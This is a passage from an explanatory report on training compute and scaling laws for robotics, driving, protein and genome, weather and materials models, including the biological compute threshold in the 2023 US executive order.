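| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |

The first two columns are better evidence that pretraining helps, because they compare the same design with and without it. GEN-1 had more data and compute than GEN-0 but also better algorithms and reinforcement learning, so the last column doesn't show how much scale contributed. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 falls short of 99% on some tasks it has tried.

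In August 2026 Generalist introduced a model that can attempt a short, simple task after one demonstration, without any change to its parameters (*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*). eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* reports a success rate of 59% and eight months of pretraining. Even 100 Nvidia H100 chips running for that long at 33% utilisation would supply 7 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the robot training compute of GR00T N1.5, so that record may be out of date.

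### Company systems since 2025

Most other leading companies start from an existing model. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) lists Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind among those that build on image-and-text models, while 1X starts from video generation and Skild AI from large-scale simulation. Nvidia also describes robot controllers built on video generators such as its Cosmos, so more of the compute that robot models inherit may come from video in future.

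Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.1 × 10²² FLOP for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and 8.8 × 10²² FLOP for Figure's Helix, both 2025 models. Its estimate for π0.5 is the same as for π0, which came out six months earlier. Epoch AI gives no estimate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics because it couldn't narrow the compute down enough.

These systems are still unreliable at many tasks. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of difficult challenges, most of them learned from less than nine hours of task-specific data. Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but was about four times slower than a person.

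### Whether larger base models help

A larger base model would raise a robot's total training compute, but it might not make the robot much better. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an essay from the US think tank FAI, argues that small image-and-text models are already good enough for their role in robots. π0 uses one with 3 billion parameters, and Helix uses one with 7 billion. These models interpret instructions and identify objects, and once they do that reliably, a better model doesn't necessarily improve the robot's movements.

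Some test results support this view. Across 29 tasks, OpenVLA had a success rate 16.5 percentage points higher than RT-2-X, a Google DeepMind model with 55 billion parameters, while using less than a fifth as much total compute. But OpenVLA also trained on a richer set of robot data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

*A1* (2026) gives clearer evidence that the robot training itself matters. On LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA scored 15.6% and OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same base model but different fine-tuning, scored 69.6%. π0 scored 53.6% with about half of OpenVLA's total training compute.

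The choice of base model still affects performance. OpenVLA's developers tried two others, IDEFICS-1 and LLaVA. The two performed about equally with one object on the table, but LLaVA's success rate was 35 points higher when the robot had to pick the right object from several. The base they finally chose had a success rate about 10 points higher than LLaVA's. In *VLA Foundry*, Mercat, Keh and colleagues (2026) also report a large improvement over their earlier robot model after switching to Qwen3-VL, an existing image-and-text model. All the base models in these experiments were far smaller than a frontier model.

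Generalist has largely stopped using base models. It says that it trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch and that doing so gives developers more control when they have enough data. If Generalist published a training compute figure for GEN-1, nearly all of it would be for robot training.

In the FAI essay, ameliakmichael suggests that frontier models might also speed up robotics by building more realistic simulators, since current ones handle friction poorly, or by inferring the motor commands missing from ordinary video. Either would ease the shortage of robot data. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that more demonstrations and larger models aren't enough without ways to use the abundant existing unstructured data. But ameliakmichael also notes that AI coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics,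 perhaps because progress still depends on collecting data in the real world.

A frontier model could also direct the robot, probably by planning what the robot does and leaving the movements to a smaller controller. It is unlikely to handle every movement itself soon, because a humanoid has to adjust its joints hundreds or thousands of times per second, and even OpenVLA outputs only about six commands per second on a consumer graphics card.

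Figure already connects its robots to OpenAI's models, and Rivière and Denain report that Elon Musk expects Grok to coordinate Tesla's Optimus robots. Epoch AI's counting rule includes the language model's training compute, so the total for a robot directed by Grok 4 would be at least 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even if its developers had hardly increased the compute used for robot training. PaLM-SayCan set its record in the same way, because its total included the compute used to train PaLM.

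### Driving data and the limits of the car's computer

Self-driving companies can collect data much more easily than robotics companies. Whenever someone drives a car with the right sensors, it can record its surroundings, steering and speed, as well as how other people drive. But the finished model has to run on a computer in the car and react almost immediately, so a very large model would be too slow. In simulated tests by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, the planning model generated 128 possible paths every tenth of a second.

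In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo measured how such models improve with scale. They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The models received a simplified description of the scene instead of camera images. It included the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The models used five seconds of this history to predict the next 11 seconds of movement one step at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens.

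The team trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters at seven compute budgets. For each budget, they found the model size with the lowest error, and then fitted:

best N ∝ C^0.63 and best D ∝ C^0.44

N and C are again parameters and training compute, while D counts driving examples instead of tokens. With ten times as much compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on 2.8 times as many examples. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that parameters and data should grow about equally for language models.

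For the same amount of training compute, however, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that a driving model needs more examples because most driving is uneventful, and fewer parameters because it has less knowledge to store. A small model suits the car's computer, and a company can improve it by training it on more data. But the best model size grows with training compute, with an exponent of 0.63, so it will eventually be too large for any given car computer. A company could then train a smaller model for longer, as many language model developers do.

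The study's training runs were small. By Waymo's formula for counting operations, a forward pass costs about 850 FLOP per parameter for each example, leaving out a smaller attention term, and training costs three times as much. One pass through all 541 million examples with the largest model would therefore take:

3 × 850 × 118 million × 541 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about a fifth of DD-PPO's total from 2019. The models in Waymo's robotaxis may be much larger.

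Prediction error fell along a power law, but it seemed to be approaching a minimum. Baniodeh and colleagues couldn't tell whether this minimum was the true limit, set by how unpredictable traffic is, or a result of their simplified inputs and overlapping training examples.

For *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo let the models drive in 30-second simulations, because lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better driving. A small mistake can put the car in a situation where it makes a larger one. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. Failures became steadily rarer as training compute increased. The paper concludes that more data and compute can improve driving in the real world, but the study tested driving only in simulation.

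Training on the recorded movements of other road users also helped. Models trained without the Waymo car's own movements could still predict them reasonably well, and ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. The same cars had recorded both kinds of data, so recordings from other sources might be less useful.

### What other driving companies have disclosed

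Baniodeh and colleagues also summarise earlier scaling studies, all of which used less data or compute. The British company Wayve trained GAIA-1, a world model that generates driving video, on 4,700 hours of driving. The US company Nuro stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP and found that its largest models had begun to overfit, learning details of the training data that did not carry over to new situations. The DriveGPT team looked for the best balance of model size and data only at budgets up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Researchers are also actively studying models that work directly from camera images. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested such models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving.

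Tesla has not published a FLOP total for its driving software. Companies often announce the size of their computing clusters instead, but that is little help in estimating the training compute of any one model. A cluster of 50,000 H100 chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per day at 33% utilisation, more than twice the total for GR00T N1.5. A driving company would also use those chips to process recordings, run simulations and test many designs. To estimate a model's training compute, outsiders would need to know how many of the chips it used and for how long.

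## Protein and genome models

Biologists have far more ready-made training data than robot developers, because sequencing machines have filled public databases with billions of protein and DNA sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so researchers can write it as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does.

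Epoch AI divides protein models into two families. Protein language models learn to predict the amino acids in a sequence, much as a text model predicts words, and researchers then adapt them to many tasks. Specialised protein models predict one kind of property, such as a protein's shape. Genome models work like protein language models but process DNA, which has only four kinds of nucleotide.

The table shows the main steps in each group. The figures for the two Evo models come from *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues), and the others come from Epoch AI.

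| Model | Type | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM1b | Protein language | Facebook | December 2020 | 5.1 × 10²¹ |
| ProtBERT-BFD | Protein language | Technical University of Munich and partners | May 2021 | 3.9 × 10²² |
| ESM2-15B | Protein language | Meta | July 2022 | 7.4 × 10²² |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein language | Tsinghua University, BioMap | July 2023 | 6.2 × 10²³ |
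| ESM3 | Protein language | EvolutionaryScale | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| AlphaFold | Specialised | DeepMind | January 2020 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaFold 2 | Specialised | DeepMind | November 2020 | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaFold 3 | Specialised | Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 4.1 × 10²² |
| Evo | Genome | Arc Institute and partners | February 2024 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Evo 2 | Genome | Arc Institute and partners | February 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

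AlphaFold 2 set off much of the current interest in AI for biology, but it took less compute to train than ESM1b, which came out two weeks later. It relies on multiple sequence alignments, which line up related proteins from many species. As Latent Space's *ESM* explains, two positions that tend to change together over evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 could use this clue instead of learning everything from sequences alone. It also had far fewer examples of its main task, since the Protein Data Bank, the main archive of measured structures, held only about 213,000 entries in early 2024.

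The Evo 2 figure is easy to reproduce. The model has 40.3 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, so by the 6ND rule:

6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate leaves out the extra computation for long sequences, and Evo 2 can process a million nucleotides at once. But Brixi and colleagues used sequences of at most 8,192 nucleotides for 7.7 trillion of the 9.3 trillion training nucleotides, so this affects only the last part of training. Nvidia reports that the run used 2,048 H100 chips. At 33% utilisation, it would have taken about 39 days.

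The same rule gives 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP for xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has 100 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. Its developers used 768 A100 chips for 163 days. That implies a utilisation of only 18%, so the chips were probably idle or doing other work part of the time. For ESM3, the rule gives 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP if its 98 billion parameters saw each of its 771 billion unique tokens once. The reported total is 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model must have trained on the data about 2.4 times.

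### Whether growth has slowed

In a study of 361 biology models, Epoch AI looked for a change in the growth rate of training compute. Only 163 had a compute estimate, of which 66 were protein or genome language models and 97 were specialised models. Epoch AI kept only those that were among the four largest of their family when they came out, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones.

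It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time. It also tried two joined lines, testing the bend at each month that left at least five models on each line. It chose between the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that is lower, and therefore better, for closer and simpler fits. It repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how stable the results were.

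For protein language models, the best fit had a break in May 2021, after which compute grew 3.7-fold per year, with an interval from 2.0 to 6.0. For specialised models, the break came in May 2022, and compute then grew 2.2-fold per year, with an interval from 1.1 to 7.4. Epoch AI also tried keeping only the largest model at each date, or the ten largest:

| Models kept at each date | Language models: break | Language models: growth per year since | Specialised models: break | Specialised models: growth per year since |
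|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2021 | 4.0 (2.0 to 7.5) | December 2020 | 2.3 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| 4 | May 2021 | 3.7 (2.0 to 6.0) | May 2022 | 2.2 (1.1 to 7.4) |
| 10 | September 2021 | 2.7 (0.7 to 8.3) | December 2022 | 4.3 (0.3 to 22) |

Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI described the pattern in 2025 as rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 followed by a "notable slowdown". The statistical evidence for this is weak. Fitting two lines instead of one lowered the BIC by 2.09 for language models and by 6.67 for specialised ones, which by the usual rule of thumb favours a break by about 3 to 1 and 28 to 1. But in the resamples, the difference for each family ranged from overwhelming support for a break to a mild preference for a single line. Using ten models instead of four even reverses which family has grown faster.

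If the trend did break, growth in biology slowed compared with its own past, but not necessarily compared with other fields. The interval for growth in frontier language models, four- to sixfold per year, lies entirely within the interval for protein language models.

Much of the early growth came from a very low starting point, as it did in games after DQN. UDSMProt, a protein language model from September 2019, was trained with 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. ProtBERT-BFD used about 61,000 times as much 20 months later, a rate of growth no field could sustain. The early data are also sparse, since Epoch AI included pre-2020 models only if they were already well known.

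The later growth rate also depends on the starting model. Training compute rose 4.6-fold per year from ESM1b to ESM3, but only 2.9-fold per year starting from ProtBERT-BFD, five months after ESM1b. Epoch AI dates AlphaFold by its January 2020 paper, which makes the 30-fold rise to AlphaFold 2 look as if it took less than a year. But DeepMind had already entered AlphaFold in a prediction contest in December 2018, so the real gap was about two years. From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3, compute grew 2.1-fold per year, close to Epoch AI's estimate for specialised models.

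The case for a slowdown since Evo 2 is perhaps stronger. At 3.7-fold growth per year, the record would have reached about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by May 2026. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey of biology models, the top of the reported range was still around 10²⁴ FLOP, although the survey had compute estimates for only a small share of the models and little information about those that drug companies keep private.

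### Scaling laws for proteins

Protein models follow scaling laws, at least for the error they are trained to reduce. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* reports experiments with more than 300 models, from 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters, and compares two training methods. A causal model predicts the next amino acid from the ones before it, as GPT-3 does with words. A masked model, such as ESM2, predicts hidden amino acids from the sequence on both sides.

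With ten times more compute, the best masked model is about six times as large and trains on 70% more data. The best causal model is about four times as large and trains on three times as much data. The masked result is close to what Kaplan and colleagues first recommended for text, while the causal result is nearer to the Chinchilla rule.

The available data limited both causal and masked protein models. With repeated training on UniRef, the standard protein database, causal models improved less and less and masked models began to overfit. Adding metagenomic sequences, which come from sequencing all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents, helped with both problems.

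Researchers disagree about how much protein models can still gain from more training compute. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) found diminishing returns from larger models and a plateau in training loss. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) concludes that protein models still look undertrained well past the point that would be optimal for text. Both findings could be true, because a model can be too large for its data and still benefit from longer training.

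ProGen3, a causal model from the US company Profluent, is the largest test of compute-optimal scaling laws for protein models. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes how Profluent fitted these laws and used them to plan a model with 46 billion parameters, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. A published figure for its training compute is hard to find. Counting every parameter gives 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but the model is a sparse mixture of experts. Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* reports that this sparsity gives a speedup of about four times, which suggests a total closer to 10²³ FLOP.

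Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a more useful protein model. The larger ProGen3 models could generate proteins from a wider range of families, but the share of generated proteins that living cells could produce rose only slightly, according to a review of recent scaling studies by arogozhnikov (2026). The review also describes a model with about a billion parameters that, after a little fine-tuning, predicted which amino acids touch each other better than a larger model did.

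### The ProteinGym plateau

The clearest evidence against scaling comes from ProteinGym, a benchmark built from laboratory experiments that measure how mutations affect a protein's fitness, meaning how well it works, how stable it is or how well cells grow with it. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 154 of these experiments and found that ESM2 with 650 million parameters did better than the 3-billion and 15-billion versions. Earlier results showed the same pattern in other model families. The 3-billion version of xTrimoPGLM beat the 10-billion and 100-billion versions, and the 1-billion and 3-billion versions of ProGen3 beat the 10-billion and 46-billion versions.

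Hou and colleagues traced the problem to the way researchers extract a fitness estimate from a model that never trained on fitness. They compare the probability, p, that the model gives to the natural protein and to the mutated one:

score = log p(mutated protein) − log p(natural protein)

A score near zero suggests that a mutation is harmless, and a very negative score suggests that it is damaging. If a large model assigns almost all the probability to the natural amino acid at every position, every mutation gets a very negative score, and the scores no longer separate harmful mutations from harmless ones. A very small model assigns roughly equal probability to nearly every amino acid, so it rates all mutations as harmless.

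The protein language model ESM2 predicted the effects of mutations in PTEN, a human protein that suppresses tumours, better with 150 million parameters than with 8 million or 15 billion. In experiments, about 20% of PTEN mutations did serious damage. The 150-million-parameter model reproduced this split, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with measured cell growth and 0.46 with measured stability. Both correlations were below 0.3 for the other two models.

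Across the benchmark, predictions were best when the model gave the natural amino acids a probability of around 30%. On proteins in this range, all sizes of ESM2 performed about equally well. The larger versions did worse on average because they gave more proteins probabilities above this range. Random choices made during training also affect these probabilities. When Hou and colleagues compared five copies of an older ESM model that differed only in those choices, the probability of the natural sequence varied substantially between copies for about a tenth of the proteins.

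This explanation makes the plateau weaker evidence against scaling, because a large model may contain relevant knowledge that a simple probability ratio doesn't reveal. ProGen3 offers some support for this. According to arogozhnikov, its raw performance often peaked at about 3 billion parameters, but usually kept improving with model size after further training on laboratory measurements.

Still, other approaches perform better with less compute. ProSST, which led the ProteinGym ranking when arogozhnikov wrote in February 2026, also takes the protein's structure as input and performed best with only 110 million parameters. Larger versions had lower prediction error but did worse on the benchmark. The leading methods combine alignments with structures, and even simple methods of this kind beat language models with billions of parameters.

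A single average score over ProteinGym hides differences between its experiments. Carlin objects that the benchmark mixes measurements as different as binding, reaction rate and growth. In some experiments, engineers were adapting a protein to a new molecule, but the models get no information about that molecule.

Evo 2 sits near the bottom of the ranking, despite having more training compute than any protein model in the table above. But Brixi and colleagues found it competitive with the best protein models that predict sequences one step at a time, and better than other models at predicting the fitness of RNA that does not code for proteins. They had deliberately left viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) out of the training data. As a result, Evo 2's scores had no correlation with the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses, and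 ProteinGym includes viral proteins.

### Which data are scarce

In 2026 Epoch AI reviewed 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. Its impression was that data availability and quality limited progress more than compute did. NTI, a US security organisation, also calls data a critical bottleneck in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), which is based partly on interviews with experts. NTI notes that companies are turning to private datasets. For example, Boltz has agreed to train models on data from the drug maker Pfizer.

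Protein models have not run short of raw sequences so far. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, from 2024, estimates that public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, ten times what the largest models had used. Developers have since used much of that surplus. ESMC, the 2026 successor to ESM2, trained on 2.8 billion sequences, and ProGen3's dataset has 3.4 billion.

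New sequences arrive too slowly to keep up with compute. If compute grows 3.7-fold per year, the scaling laws above imply that masked models need about 35% more data each year and causal models 87% more. Between 2022 and 2023, MGnify, a large metagenomic database, grew by 20%. DNA is more plentiful: GenBank grew by 31%, and nearly 9 trillion nucleotides were available to train Evo 2. But not all DNA is equally useful for training. When Brixi and colleagues trained on raw genomes of complex organisms, which consist mostly of DNA outside genes, the results were poor, so they favoured DNA in and around genes and gave repetitive stretches a tenth of the normal weight.

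Measurements of protein structure and function are much rarer than sequences. The Protein Data Bank grew by only 6.5% in a year because determining a structure by experiment is slow. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* directly tests the value of more sequences, using models trained on yearly snapshots of UniRef from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of protein function improved with newer snapshots, though not every year, and showed no sign of saturation. However, according to arogozhnikov's summary, a set of laboratory measurements for one protein family helped as much as a decade of newly collected sequences. A laboratory that wants to improve one protein may therefore gain more from a few experiments than from a larger training run.

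### The case for scale from ESM's developers

The ESM team draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Alex Rives led it at Meta and then at the start-up EvolutionaryScale, now part of the non-profit Biohub. Latent Space links the team's approach to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more compute eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Alignments, a form of built-in expertise, work well where related proteins exist, but AlphaFold tends to do poorly on antibodies, which mutate so quickly that useful alignments are hard to find.

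Rives accepts that ESM2 had diminishing returns. In an interview summarised in Web Directions' *ESMFold2*, he attributes this to the data and says adding billions of noisy metagenomic sequences removed the problem in ESMC. This agrees with the separate experiments in which models trained only on UniRef stopped improving. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that larger ESMC models capture more of the contacts between distant parts of a protein, a sign that they have learned about structure.

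ESMC did not need a record amount of compute, though. MultiMolecule, a software library that includes the model, lists 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest version, less than a quarter of ESM3's total. The difference lies in how the team spent it:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 | 1.0 | 10 |
| ESM3 | 98 | about 1.8 | about 19 |
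| Evo 2 | 40 | 9.3 | about 230 |
| ESMC-6B | 6 | about 6.6 | about 1,100 |

The token counts for ESM3 and ESMC-6B are inferred from their training compute using the 6ND rule and include repeated passes through the same sequences. ESMC-6B is a small model trained for a very long time, which is a different kind of scaling from building a 100-billion-parameter model.

The team's strongest results come from ESMFold2, a structure predictor that it built on ESMC-6B and released in May 2026. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, ESMFold2 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target 50% of the time without alignments and 53% with them, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3 with alignments. The 50% and 47% figures each have a margin of error of two points, so ESMFold2's lead without alignments is small, but matching AlphaFold 3 without that model's main source of evidence is still an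 achievement.

Biohub (2026) also tested its designs in the laboratory against five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36 and 88% of the small designed proteins attached to their target, as did 15 to 29% of the antibody-like designs. These tests show that the system works, but not how much of its success came from compute, because they did not include an otherwise identical system built on a smaller ESMC.

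The team still relies indirectly on alignments. Latent Space notes that part of the training data came from AlphaFold 2's predictions, which depend on them. Using more compute at inference also improved results. When ESMFold2 generated 1,000 candidate structures and selected the one with the highest confidence score, its success rate on antibodies rose from 49% to 65%. A faster version with half as many layers in its structure-prediction module did equally well with 1,000 candidates.

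Disagreement over whether more compute improves protein models comes mostly from measuring different things. Predictions of mutation effects get worse when a model assigns too much probability to natural sequences, whereas structure prediction can benefit from everything the model has learned about which amino acids occur together. More compute therefore seems to help with structure when there are enough varied sequences to train on, but there is little evidence so far that it helps predict the effects of mutations.

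ESMFold2 also complicates the comparison of training compute by family. Under Epoch AI's rule for base models, ESMFold2's total includes the 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP used to train ESMC-6B. That would make it the largest specialised protein model here, with almost six times AlphaFold 3's compute, even if Biohub used little compute to train the structure-predicting part. The same rule affects many smaller models. Epoch AI's 2026 survey found 58 built on ESM2 alone.

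### The threshold in the 2023 executive order

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of certain AI models to report to the government on their security and on tests for dangerous capabilities. Until officials wrote a fuller definition, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because of concern that they might help someone design a pathogen or toxin.

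When the order was issued, xTrimoPGLM-100B was the only model in Epoch AI's data above the compute threshold for biological models. It exceeded the threshold by a factor of six, but its Chinese developers had finished training it months earlier. More than a dozen other models were below the threshold by less than a factor of ten. ESM3, from a US company, exceeded it by a factor of 11 in June 2024, while the order was in force. Evo 2, at 22 times the threshold, and the open release of ESMC-6B, at more than twice the threshold, came later. ProGen3 is probably close to the threshold, but could be above or below it.

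The word "primarily" left a gap in the limit for biological models. Meta's Galactica was trained with 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP on data that included protein and DNA databases, but most of the data was scientific text, so it probably did not count as biological. Epoch AI notes that a general model using 10²⁵ FLOP would typically train on about 10 trillion tokens. All 7 billion known protein sequences, at the average length in ESM3's data, come to about 2 trillion tokens. A developer could include them all without triggering either limit.

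Training compute is also an uncertain indicator of how dangerous a model is. AlphaFold 3 used far less compute than the biological threshold, although it is among the most capable models in the field. Evo 2 is far above the threshold, but when it tried to generate proteins from human viruses, the results were essentially random because Brixi and colleagues had removed the relevant data from its training set. They caution that someone could undo this protection by training the model further on viral sequences. Epoch AI's 2026 survey suggests that compute may matter even less for misuse than for biological AI in general.

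President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting requirement a month before the release of Evo 2. Some developers still take precautions voluntarily, but Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of the biology models it surveyed, excluding frontier language models.

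## Weather, materials science and mathematics systems

Weather, materials science and mathematics have far fewer models with known training compute than biology does. Epoch AI's table has seven weather models, two systems built for mathematical discovery and no materials models. The training hardware sometimes allows a rough estimate of compute for systems the table omits.

### Better forecasts without more compute

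Conventional weather forecasting programs solve the equations of physics for the atmosphere. A machine-learning model instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It typically predicts the weather 6 or 12 hours ahead, then repeats the process from each new prediction to forecast up to 15 days ahead. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for all seven models.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
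|---|---|---|---|
| MetNet | Google | March 2020 | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| DLWP | University of Washington, Microsoft | February 2021 | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| FourCastNet | Nvidia and partners | February 2022 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | July 2023 | 4.0 × 10²² |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | November 2023 | 2.1 × 10²² |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8.2 × 10²⁰ |
| FGN | Google DeepMind | June 2025 | 9.6 × 10²¹ |

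Record training compute for weather models rose about 4,200-fold from MetNet to Pangu-Weather, then stopped rising. The growth ended earlier than the publication dates suggest, because Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were both public as preprints by the end of 2022.

*GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model beat the most accurate conventional system on 90% of 1,380 targets, such as the temperature at a certain altitude several days ahead. GenCast was trained with about a twenty-sixth of GraphCast's compute. Instead of a single forecast, it generates an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that shows how uncertain the weather is. It was the first machine-learning model to clearly outperform the leading conventional ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

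Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe how FGN improved on GenCast. They trained FGN directly on a standard measure of ensemble quality, the continuous ranked probability score. For each training example, the model makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of a quantity whose true value is y:

score = (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) ÷ 2 − |x₁ − x₂| ÷ 2

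Lower scores are better. If the true temperature is 20 °C, two forecasts of 18 °C score 2, while forecasts of 18 °C and 22 °C score 0. The second term rewards the model for spreading its forecasts when it is likely to be wrong.

FGN scored better than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. It also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead, although part of that gain came from its shorter time steps.

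FGN used about 12 times as much training compute as GenCast, so the extra compute may have helped. But Alet and colleagues tested a stripped-down version of FGN with the same width and number of layers as GenCast, and it still beat GenCast on almost every target. The new training method would therefore have improved the forecasts even without a larger network.

The figure for FGN needs a correction before anyone compares it with the record. FGN consists of four separately trained models, and each took 490 chip-days on a mixture of two kinds of Google TPU. If each kind did half the work, the average peak speed was about 6.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 33% utilisation:

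490 × 86,400 × 6.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI gives exactly this figure, so its estimate seems to cover only one of the four models. All four together would have taken about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, almost the same as Pangu-Weather. The record did not clearly rise, whether one model or all four are counted.

The table omits two well-known systems, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's AIFS. Alet and colleagues include Aurora among the machine-learning models that rival or surpass the best conventional forecasts. The ensemble version of AIFS trains on a variant of the score used to train FGN. To produce a range of forecasts, it adds random noise separately at each location, while FGN feeds the same 32 random numbers into its whole network, which helps keep each forecast consistent from place to place. Epoch AI's figures also end before 2026, so a newer system may have set a record.

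### ERA5 and the length of the weather record

Most of these models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made it by combining historical observations with a single version of its physics model, the one it used for forecasts in 2016. ERA5 gives a complete description of the atmosphere on a regular grid, including places where nobody took measurements.

Forty years of ERA5 data at six-hour steps comes to only about 58,000 snapshots. Each contains many numbers (FGN predicts 87 million per step), but neighbouring places and successive hours have similar weather, so there are far fewer independent examples than numbers. A network with too many parameters can memorise particular storms instead of learning how storms develop.

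Alet and colleagues encountered overfitting when they enlarged their model, so they halved the weight that training gave to geopotential, a measure of the height at which the air has a certain pressure. This was apparently enough for a network of 180 million parameters, so the limit on useful size may be well above FGN's. But developers can't collect more past weather data, and the record grows by only one year annually. Alet and colleagues also fine-tune FGN on ECMWF's operational data, which is closer to what forecasters have each day but goes back only to 2016.

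Simulated weather could supply more examples, but a model trained on it may also learn the simulator's errors. Precise forecasts can only reach so far ahead, however much data a model has, because small unobserved differences in the atmosphere grow over time.

A growth rate fitted to the seven weather models would mean little because it depends on which model comes first. Training compute rose 2.7-fold per year from FourCastNet to FGN, but fell by about half per year from Pangu-Weather to FGN. The models also do different jobs. MetNet, for example, predicts only rain over the next few hours.

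### Models that predict the energy of atoms

Materials models learn mainly from simulations. The standard method, density functional theory (DFT), calculates the energy of an arrangement of atoms from the behaviour of its electrons. Chemists use these energies to judge whether a crystal is stable or how a molecule will react. The computation DFT requires rises with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as much.

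An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the same energy much faster. It takes the position and chemical element of every atom, and its cost grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. According to Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, such models can reduce a calculation from hours to less than a second. Researchers can then simulate how atoms move by calculating the forces on them again and again:

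force on an atom = −(change in energy ÷ change in the atom's position)

Training a model to get these forces right takes a lot of compute, because the program has to work out how the energy changes with each atom's position, and then how that result changes with each parameter. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, estimate that this doubles the computation and memory needed. Wood and colleagues reduced the compute needed for Meta's UMA models by first training the network to predict forces directly, using 16-bit numbers, and then fine-tuning it to derive the forces from the energy with 32-bit numbers. Using 16-bit numbers alone had made accuracy 20 to 50% worse.

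UMA's training compute can be estimated with a version of the 6ND rule. The network uses each parameter once for every pair of neighbouring atoms, at about 9 FLOP per pair. With 30 neighbours per atom, that comes to 270 FLOP per parameter per atom. The largest version, UMA-L, has 700 million parameters and went through 2.58 million pretraining steps of about 44,000 atoms each:

270 × 700 million × 2.58 million × 44,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²² FLOP

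Wood and colleagues report a pretraining budget on the order of 10²² FLOP, which agrees with this estimate. The true total may be somewhat higher, since the factor of 270 comes from a version that describes directions in space less finely. Pretraining took 25 days on 128 H100 chips, which implies utilisation of only about 8%, so an estimate from chip time assuming the usual 33% would have been four times too high.

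The hardware behind such models has grown very quickly. Zhou and colleagues supply the details for CHGNet, eqV2 and PET:

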